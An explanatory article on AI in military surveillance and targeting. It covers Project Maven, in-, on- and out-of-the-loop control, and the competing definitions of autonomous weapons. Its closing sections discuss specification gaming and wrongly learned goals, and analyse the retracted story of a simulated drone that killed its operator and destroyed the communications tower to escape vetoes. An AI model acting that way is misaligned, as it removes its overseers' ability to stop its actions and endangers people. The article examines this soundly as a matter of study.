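# The fear that military AI will make decisions beyond its original programming

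## How AI takes part in surveillance and targeting

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and intelligence services use for work that once took a trained person, such as watching drone video, matching reports from different sensors, proposing targets, and steering a weapon in its last seconds. Much of it is commercial AI, meaning models, chips and platforms that companies developed for the general market and then adapted to military or intelligence use. Many people fear that these systems will make decisions beyond their original programming and choose whom to watch or kill when nobody meant them to.

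The software at the centre of US targeting in 2026 is a decision-support system, which ranks, recommends or plans while a human formally decides. People usually picture an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Much of the dispute is about how much the human's formal decision matters, which depends on what the software has already done by the time a person is asked.

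### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, called the targeting cycle or the kill chain. The U.S. Army's targeting manual lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers use this sequence mainly for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the ordinary plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* classifies an attack as deliberate targeting if there is time to add the target to the air mission schedule, even if the target moves. AI mostly offers speed, so it could change dynamic targeting the most.

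Finding means noticing that something might be a target. AI does much of this work because cameras have long produced more footage than people can watch. In 2022, the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite operator, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's satellite imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. A vision model, a program trained to recognise things in pictures, goes through the footage instead. It draws a box round each thing it recognises and labels it, for example as "truck".

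Fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is and what it is. In a note to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, Italy places positive identification in this step. Software helps by matching data from different sensors. It lines up a drone picture, a radar return and an intercepted radio signal by place and time, and proposes that all three belong to one vehicle. Identification is hard because it depends on more than appearance. The US definition of a target, recorded in a later edition of the NATO doctrine, is an entity or object that performs a function for the threat. A camera can show a truck, but a person or a program has to infer that the truck carries rockets for an enemy unit.

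Tracking means following a target as it moves. The software must repeatedly determine whether, for example, a truck leaving an underpass is the same one that entered it.

The "target" step is the decision whether to strike, and with what. Officers check the rules of engagement and the lists of protected sites, estimate the harm to civilians and pick a weapon. Software can rank the candidate targets and propose the aircraft or gun best placed to reach each one. A large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, plans and code in response to instructions) can draft the options in prose.

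In the engage step, a person usually releases the weapon, but AI may still play a part in the final seconds. Some attack drones carry a small computer that compares the camera image with the object the operator marked and keeps steering towards that object after jamming cuts the radio link. The operator chooses the target, but the software then determines which part of the image still shows it.

The last step in the targeting cycle is assessing the result of the strike. Vision models can compare images from before and after, and an error at this stage can lead forces to strike a wreck again or remove a working launcher from the target list.

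### Written rules and trained models

Whether a system can exceed its "original programming" depends on what that programming is, and surveillance and targeting systems contain two very different kinds.

The older type of AI follows written rules. The U.S. Department of Defense, presenting its AI work in 2017, defined an algorithm as a set of rules for solving a problem. A targeting program might contain the rule "if the object lies within 500 metres of a hospital on the list, block the request and warn the user". Someone other than the rule's author can read it, see that 500 metres is too short and change it. If the program does something unwelcome, either somebody wrote the rule badly or its author didn't anticipate the situation.

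To train a model, engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. They feed it a picture that a person has already labelled. The function produces a guess, and the program measures how far the guess is from the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats the process with the next picture. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* says the US military has at least 4 million human-labelled images. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, described one of its algorithms in 2017 as about 75 lines of code inside a larger container of software and hardware. None of those lines needs to describe a truck. The model learns what to treat as a truck from the labelled pictures, and this is stored in the weights, so an engineer can't find it by reading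 the code.

The model outputs a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the score at which a box appears on the screen. That choice is harder when targets are rare. Suppose a camera passes over 10,000 vehicles, ten of them rocket launchers, and the model catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other vehicles. It will flag nine launchers and about 100 harmless vehicles, so more than nine in ten flags will be wrong even though nothing has malfunctioned.

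Language models also get their weights from data, but part of their "programming" is the instructions that a user, such as an officer, types in ordinary words at the moment of use.

The phrase "beyond its original programming" has no single meaning. Software built from written rules can hardly go beyond its programming, because it does what its code specifies, whether or not anyone wanted that result. For a trained model, the closest equivalent to programming is the training data, the measure of error that training reduced, and the intentions of the people who built it, and these may not agree.

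### Project Maven

Project Maven, the best-documented example of such a system, grew out of the problem of unwatched drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the project, recounts that Cukor wanted AI to process the footage, and that a colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified clips. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This convinced Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who founded the project in April 2017 with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2017). According to the memo, as quoted by GovConWire, the first stage was to supply "vision algorithms for object detection, classification, and alerts". Cukor's team began with 38 classes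 of object.

Maven's team first deployed its algorithms in Somalia, before the end of 2017. The special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Later, with a contractor's help, the operators got some value from them, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong.

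Somalia, where the military first tried Maven, offers a rough test of the claim that such software spares civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after (figures relayed in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, 2026). Recorded deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to about 0.5. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because in the same period the United States loosened its targeting rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

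After its employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew its contract, and it stopped supplying algorithms to the project in 2019. Palantir, which sells software for combining data, built the prototype that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US regional command used the system by March 2026. That month the Pentagon's leadership ordered that it become a program of record, which is a permanent line in the budget.

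### What the Maven Smart System does

Most of the system's parts resemble civilian technology. Vision models sort photographs and count cars, boards like those that steer drones also go into robots and security cameras, companies use data platforms to combine sales and stock records, and language models answer office workers' questions. However, the system's vision models often get further training on military images. Palantir's platform connects the parts.

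The user sees a map with live video beside it. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, by Manson's count. When a vision model detects a possible target, a yellow box appears around it. The user can select the box, call up nearby aircraft and guns, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, showed this sequence at a Palantir event in March 2026 and said it used to take hours. The weapon in his demonstration was a heavy machine gun on an armoured vehicle, according to a report on Awesome Capital's site (2026).

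CSIS concludes that the system speeds up targeting without loss of judgement, but its evidence is about output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison shows a large saving in labour, but it does not measure how many targets were correctly chosen or how long anybody looked at each.

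Language models came later, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would use the platform to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. The models let an analyst ask questions in plain English, search for patterns across thousands of detections and request possible courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but this large claim rests on one unnamed source. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, sources described analysts passing satellite and drone imagery to Claude and other language models to identify potential targets, and officials using the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. The Pentagon dropped Claude in 2026 after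 a dispute over permitted uses, and Maven's users now work with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to a senior official in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

People still review and validate the labels, pick the target, choose among the ranked options and give the order. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans are responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But the division of labour is adjustable. A Palantir manager told Janes, a defence publication, that the system adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds, and that a human stays in the loop. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* gives an example in which the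 platform sends the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile.

### One truck, from detection to recommendation

In the invented example below, US forces are hunting mobile rocket launchers, and a flatbed truck is parked behind a warehouse on the edge of a town. The sequence follows Maven's workflow as far as public accounts describe it, but the mistakes are made up. A word in brackets marks who or what makes each choice.

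When a drone searches for launchers, people make some of the selections and a vision model makes others. For example, engineers decide months earlier which classes of object the model reports and how high a score an object needs before the model draws a box around it. An officer then makes launchers a priority and chooses the district the drone will watch. As the drone passes over, the model boxes a truck and labels it a possible launcher. It leaves a bus, two vans and a shape under a tarpaulin unboxed, and probably nobody will look at those again. An analyst sees the box, enlarges the picture and accepts the label.

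The platform now links the truck to a radio signal from 200 metres away and to a satellite image of a similar vehicle at an enemy depot the day before (machine). The truck drives off, and tracking software keeps the label on it through traffic (machine). The analyst asks the language model what is known about the vehicle. The model generates a fluent paragraph that includes the depot and the signal but leaves out a report that a building firm rents the warehouse (machine). Based on that paragraph, the analyst nominates the truck as a target (person). The recommendation algorithm lists three ways to strike it, with an armed drone first because it would arrive soonest (machine). A second officer compares them, checks the protected sites and the estimate of civilian harm, and picks the drone (person). The recommendation goes to the commander with the authority to approve it.

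By that point, machines have made six choices and people have made five. None of the machines' choices was a decision to kill anyone, but each shaped what the next person had to work with. Much of the truck's history that the commander now sees is model output. To reject the recommendation for the right reason, the commander would have to know about the building firm.

### Three claims inside one fear

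Someone who worries that military AI will "decide for itself" could mean any of three things about that truck, and each requires different evidence.

One concern is unintended behaviour, in which the system does something that neither its designers nor its operators wanted. For example, a model may mistake a builder's truck for a launcher because the pipes on its back resemble launch tubes, or a language model may propose a plan its user never asked for. This is a claim about how machines behave, so tests and accident records can provide evidence for or against it.

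In the gradual delegation account, people choose to transfer decisions to machines step by step, and nothing has to malfunction for this to happen. For example, an analyst who checks every yellow box this year might check one in ten next year, and the year after that the boxes might go directly to the target list. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, told Manson that "[u]ltimately all this stuff will become automated."

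Human approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the time, information or authority to judge the case. The commander still signs, so the process still formally includes a person. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

A system could work exactly as its makers intended while people delegated more to it every year and approved its output without reading it. Better engineering would reduce a detector's mistakes, but it would not give a commander more time to review the results. People may well stop checking a detector that is nearly always right.

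## What makes a system autonomous, and where the human stands

Under U.S. policy, a strike on the truck involves no autonomous weapon if the commander approves it, even though machines made six of the eleven earlier choices. Governments classify weapons by who selects the target and whether anyone has to act before the weapon engages it. These criteria cover only a narrow part of the targeting cycle, so the classification is a poor measure of how much of the judgement came from software. It still matters because special approval rules and any future treaty apply only to the systems it covers.

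### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and academics often describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the system's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a given target or person until a human approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising human stops it. With a human out of the loop, no human can approve or stop an individual action once the system has been activated.

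If the operator falls asleep, a system with a human "in" the loop will carry out no attacks, whereas one with a human "on" the loop will go ahead with all of them.

| Position of the human | Who selects the target | Who can stop the action | What happens if communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A human, or software whose choice a human must approve | The human, by withholding approval; after release, sometimes nobody | No new attack can start, but a weapon already in flight may carry on to the approved target |
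| On the loop | The system, within limits that people set beforehand | The supervisor, if there is time to notice and react | It depends on the design: the system holds fire, or it carries on without a supervisor |
| Out of the loop | The system, within limits that people set beforehand | Nobody, once the system is active | Nothing changes, because the system does not need the link |

Communications fail constantly in a war with heavy jamming, so the last column matters a lot. A drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its radio link no longer has a human on the loop. But a drone can resist jamming without being autonomous. It may navigate to an area with no human guidance and still need an operator to select and approve the target (Outlook India, 2026).

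The loop terms aren't agreed legal categories, and they only roughly fit official definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

### Four definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, so the US definition covers systems with a human "on the loop" as well as those with a human "out of the loop".

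A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying possible targets, bringing them to the operator's attention, ranking the ones the operator selects, timing the shot and steering the weapon to the target. The boundary depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, such as a column that a drone has just filmed, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends the weapon to look for any tank of a given model leaves the selection to the weapon.

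According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same definition, but refers to applying force to targets where the directive says "engage". This definition does not require AI. The sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape, movement or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile that people defined in advance, so the person who activates the weapon may not know which object it will hit, or when.

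China's definition is far narrower. Its 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons listed five characteristics. The weapon must be lethal, operate with no human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to terminate once started. It must also kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and it must learn from its environment, expanding its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition. Very few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so a ban based on them would restrict few weapons that armies want.

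China's is also the only one of the four definitions that includes the feared behavior, a machine exceeding its programming. Under the other three, a weapon can be fully autonomous and always do exactly what its designers wanted.

The newest definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts weapons judged indiscriminate or excessively injurious. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report setting out elements for a possible instrument. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the report's definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under this definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life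 as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Before the adoption, the group's Chair put on record how to read this definition. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he said that a system's purpose is irrelevant and that "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." He added that if the people planning or carrying out an attack have identified a particular formation, they have determined the target, but if they have specified only a category and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the system still meets the definition. An earlier draft, the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), similarly states after its opening that an operator who sets the target's parameters does not thereby take the system out of the category.

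Sari thinks the adopted wording leaves unclear which equipment counts as part of a weapon. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated combination", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor may find the target, a program elsewhere may validate it, and whichever gun is nearest may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, the phrase could make equipment part of an autonomous weapon merely because it is capable of contributing, and governments might then have to give that equipment the legal review required for new weapons. The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

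### What states agreed about human control

The Geneva elements include more than a definition. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later, records the Chair's summary that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, that compliance requires human judgement and control, and that states should reduce risks throughout a system's life and keep people accountable. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding.

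This text refers to "human judgement and control" without specifying when a person has to decide, so the phrase does not mean a human in the loop. That is why Turkey, Russia, Austria and the United States could all accept the text. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants states to decide for themselves what forms control should take, while Austria insists that humans must always remain in control. Reuters reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement.

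Countries cut some of the text's content to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute.

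The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for two further limits: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus looks the same throughout, so a weapon that selects targets by appearance can't detect when the bus has stopped being a lawful target.

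Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years developing an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Five hard cases

The table below applies the four definitions to five cases. Several entries are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings, and the Geneva column is the least certain.

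| Case | U.S. directive | Red Cross | China, 2018 | Geneva, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine set off by pressure | Outside the directive | Fits the wording | No | Doubtful |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No |
| Loitering anti-radar munition | Autonomous | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ship's air defence in automatic mode | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Yes | No | Probably |
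| Recommendation that an officer approves | Usually outside the directive | No | No | Usually no |

A **landmine** selects its victim crudely, by exploding when someone steps on it. Whoever lays it does not know who that will be, and nobody approves the explosion. It arguably meets four of China's five conditions and fails only because it cannot learn. The U.S. directive excludes mines. The Geneva wording requires a system to identify a target, which a pressure fuse hardly does. The ICRC, however, proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them.

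The classification of a **homing missile** depends on when it locks on. If the operator locks it onto a frigate before launch, a human has clearly selected the target. Some missiles switch on their seeker only near the end of the flight and lock onto what they find there. The directive still classes these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fires such a missile at a frigate and a tanker sails into the area before it arrives, the missile may lock onto either ship. The hardware is the same with or without the tanker, so the classification depends on how well the crew knew what would be there.

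Ukraine's new interceptor drones also rely on a human to choose the target, according to the defence ministry's account in Outlook India. The operator selects an incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then carries out most of the remaining steps.

A **loitering anti-radar munition** circles over an area until a radar switches on, then dives at it. Israel's Harpy has been able to do this since the early 1990s, and it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. The operator chooses the area and the class of target, but not the individual radar. Such a weapon needs only written rules for recognising a radar signal, not a trained model, so a machine can select its own targets without going beyond its original programming.

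A **ship's air defence in automatic mode** is older still. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the Phalanx, a gun system that entered U.S. service in 1980. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. It works this way because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, which leaves little time for a person to approve each burst. The crew makes its main decision earlier, when it turns the automatic mode on. An operator can still order the gun to stop, so the human is on the loop, but has very little time to notice a mistake.

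The directive treats such defences as autonomous weapons but exempts some of them from its senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the systems target only equipment. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It is less clear whether these defences fall under the Geneva wording, because destroying an incoming missile kills nobody. But a gun that can shoot down a missile can probably shoot down a crewed aircraft too, and the Chair's emphasis on capability suggests that this is enough for the wording to cover it.

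Finally, **a recommendation that an officer approves**, such as the proposal to strike the truck, ordinarily falls outside all four definitions because a person must approve the strike before the weapon is used. If the software is part of a weapon system, the United States would class the whole system as semi-autonomous. Only the Geneva wording leaves some doubt, because a network that operates with approval today may be capable of operating without it.

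The results are unrelated to technical sophistication. A gun system from 1980 is autonomous on three of the four definitions, while a chain of vision and language models that assembles the whole case for a strike is usually autonomous on none. Someone worried about machine judgement in war would probably rank them the other way round. The definitions depend on whether a person has to act between the selection of a target and its engagement, but not on how much that person knew.

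### How one weapon changes category

The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is set up and used. Anduril, a U.S. defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one, through system design and standard procedure.

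An army could reverse that arrangement without building a new drone. It would have to change the software setting that makes the drone wait and the procedure that requires the operator to decide. The two versions would look identical to an observer on the ground.

When a weapon has more than one mode, it is hard to establish afterwards what it did. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone had selected its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out its precision strikes. Wreckage can show what a weapon's computer was capable of, but that does not prove which mode was switched on. The same limit applies to the wreckage of the Russian drone that reportedly picked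 its own aiming point at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

A weapon can change category without a change of setting. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because people have selected a specific target group. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, they are selecting targets in a way that nobody did at launch. The directive doesn't specify how tightly bound a group must be or how long the original selection remains valid.

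The definitions treat changeable weapons differently. The Geneva text is based on capability, so an Altius that could complete an attack alone would arguably count as autonomous even if an operator approved every strike. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon by promising to use it cautiously, but the definition may also cover many drones that always have a human in the loop. The directive relies more on intended use. A weapon is exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously, and commanders may not use or modify it outside its approved category without new approval. The word "intended" weakens this rule, because a capability that the Pentagon does not plan to use need not trigger the review.

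### What the U.S. directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets out a process for approving weapons that select their own targets, so it does not prohibit them. People often cite the directive as the rule that keeps a human in the loop of American weapons, but it contains no such rule.

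On that route, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Reviewers check the design, the testing plans and the legal position, among other things. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement, the U.S. mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the situation. A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that requiring approval of every shot would make the Phalanx useless against the missiles it is built to stop, and a commander who turns it on in an empty stretch of ocean has already exercised considerable judgement. But the same wording could also cover a commander who releases a drone over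 a town with a list of vehicle types to attack. Both commanders make a decision before activation, and the directive does not specify how much that decision must settle.

Its scope is narrower than its reputation, too. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and it excludes three categories that matter for commercial AI:

- **Unarmed platforms.** A surveillance drone that picks which person to follow is outside the directive, even if its video later leads to a strike.
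- **Cyberspace capabilities.** Software that selects a computer network and disables it is outside as well, whatever depends on that network.
- **Systems that are not weapon systems.** This takes out most decision-support software, including a language model that summarises the evidence against a target.

Other laws and Pentagon policies still apply to these systems, including the department's ethical principles for AI. But the systems don't have to go through the senior review for autonomous weapons, and the standard of appropriate human judgement over the use of force does not formally apply to them. The White House has ordered a revision of the directive, and Just Security recommends that the Pentagon use the revision to clarify how the directive would treat AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

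Officials' public assurances are usually stricter than the directive. The Diplomatic Insight's *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap* reports that Admiral Cooper confirmed humans make the final call on strikes in Epic Fury, the U.S. operation against Iran. Outlook India reports that the Israel Defense Forces maintain that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons using AI must remain under human control. That promise is looser, because a Phalanx would satisfy it if an operator were ready to stop the weapon.

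Such assurances may well be accurate, but they describe how forces operate now, while Directive 3000.09 governs which weapons they may field. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, and no Pentagon statement denying it. The Pentagon could introduce one without violating the directive, provided the weapon passed both reviews.

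## What it means for a system to act beyond its programming

A gun or a drone can select its own targets and still do exactly what its designers wanted, so the fear that a machine will exceed its programming is separate from the question of autonomy. An old objection to that fear is that a computer only does what somebody programmed it to do.

### Where the objection holds and where it fails

The objection is right about the hardware. A drone's chip adds and multiplies numbers in the order its code specifies, whether it is running a trained model or a payroll program. Nothing in the machine can override the code, so a drone cannot discard its instructions and make up new ones.

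Programmers who write a system's rules more or less decide what it will do, but a trained model's weights determine what it does in situations the programmers never considered. The word "programming" is therefore misleading when people take it to mean that the programmers decided what the machine would do.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 surprises from AI research, retells a famous case involving the Go program AlphaGo. During its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move on the fifth line of the board that players learn from a young age to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind, which built the program, recalled that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo's code did not specify it, but the program's training had rewarded winning, and the move helped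 it win.

A machine always follows its code, but it often does things people did not intend, and it can do so while scoring well on the objective its designers set.

### Five kinds of unintended behaviour

Five different things can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, and they call for different repairs.

**Malfunction** means that part of a system fails to do what it was designed to do. For example, a lens cracks, a memory chip corrupts a number, or a programmer types metres where the rest of the code expects feet. A military example is probably the Russian attack drone that hit an apartment building on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The cause of the collision isn't public, so the drone may have had a fault, or its builders may have given it no good way to avoid walls.

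**Misclassification under distribution shift** happens when the conditions in use differ from the data a model was trained on. A vision model gives a score to any picture, and a high score looks the same on the screen whether or not the model was trained on similar scenes. The detector in the earlier example flags one harmless vehicle in a hundred, or about 100 out of 10,000. In an imagined winter campaign, snow on timber lorries makes their loads look like launch tubes, and the rate rises to five in a hundred. The detector now flags about 500 harmless vehicles out of 10,000, although its software has not changed.

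An enemy can also cause the shift on purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt the drones' image recognition. It's unclear how well the sheeting works.

DeepMind (2020) defines **specification gaming** as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It is common in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Because the training process can measure only the reward, it strengthens a loophole as readily as a good solution. Military researchers have encountered this, though only in simulation. *On games and simulators as a platform for development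 of artificial intelligence* (2021), a study of simulators for training AI in command and control, notes that learning agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator and pick up unrealistic behaviour that its designers did not intend. The study suggests using such agents to find and fix the simulator's flaws.

**A goal learned wrongly in training** is harder to detect, because the reward can be correct in every training run. For example, an interceptor drone might be rewarded for bringing down hostile aircraft, and in all 10,000 training runs the hostile aircraft might happen to be the fastest thing in the sky. "Attack the hostile aircraft" and "attack the fastest aircraft" would then earn identical scores, so nothing in the training would favour one over the other. If the drone has learned to attack the fastest aircraft, it will pass every test that resembles its training. In combat it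 might attack a friendly jet even if its sensors have correctly identified the jet as friendly, so better cameras wouldn't fix the problem.

**Learning that continues after deployment** changes a system's weights while it is in use, so the system gradually becomes different from the one people tested. For example, a surveillance drone might treat every detection an analyst accepts as a new training example. If the analysts in one district are hunting a man in a white pickup, they might accept most of the pickups the drone flags. A month later, the drone could be flagging nearly every pickup in every district, even though nobody has written new code.

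Replacing a cracked lens or collecting pictures of snow won't help if the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, which was the problem with the most famous rogue drone of recent years.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, the drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them, but a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator, "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". After its trainers began taking points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication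 tower that carried the operator's orders.

Hamilton described this as a simulation that had taken place, but it never happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation* reproduces a notice that the Royal Aeronautical Society added to its report on 2 June. In the notice, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated, and an Air Force spokesperson also denied the story. The War Zone pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base. But Hamilton ran an operations group at Eglin, and his own denial covers simulations.

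The story therefore isn't evidence of anything a machine has done. Hamilton still called it "a plausible outcome", and that claim can be tested with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a drone is trained to maximise its score, and it earns 10 points for destroying a site and 0 for obeying a veto. At a vetoed site, training then pushes it towards firing. If disobeying the veto carries a penalty of P points, firing earns 10 − P. With a penalty of 5, firing still scores 5 points more than obeying. The scores are equal at a penalty of 10, so the penalty must exceed 10 before obeying scores better. If the scoring program detects only half of the forbidden strikes, the average penalty is P/2, and P must exceed 20.

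The attack on the operator follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose that a mission has 20 sites and the operator vetoes 30 per cent of them. An obedient drone destroys 14 sites and earns 140 points. A drone that kills the operator at the start can destroy all 20 and earn 200, less whatever its trainers deduct for the killing. To deter the killing, that deduction must exceed 60 points. It must also grow with the length of the mission, since longer missions have more vetoes. A deduction of 50 points is enough for 16 sites, where killing the operator gains 48 points, but not for 17, where it gains 51. Engineers who tested such a drone only on short missions could see it obey every time.

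If the rules deduct points for firing after a veto and for killing the operator, but do not mention the tower, the drone loses no points for destroying it. Destroying the tower also stops the vetoes from arriving, so the drone earns 200 points again.

Rewarding the drone for obeying doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If it gets 12 points for obeying a veto and 10 for destroying a site, it scores highest by proposing targets that the operator is certain to refuse.

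In each of these cases, the behaviour people fear is the one that scores highest under the rules. The drone doesn't need resentment or a wish to be free to act this way. Its trainers wanted it to destroy the sites the operator approved, but the specification they wrote rewarded it for destroying sites whether or not the operator approved them.

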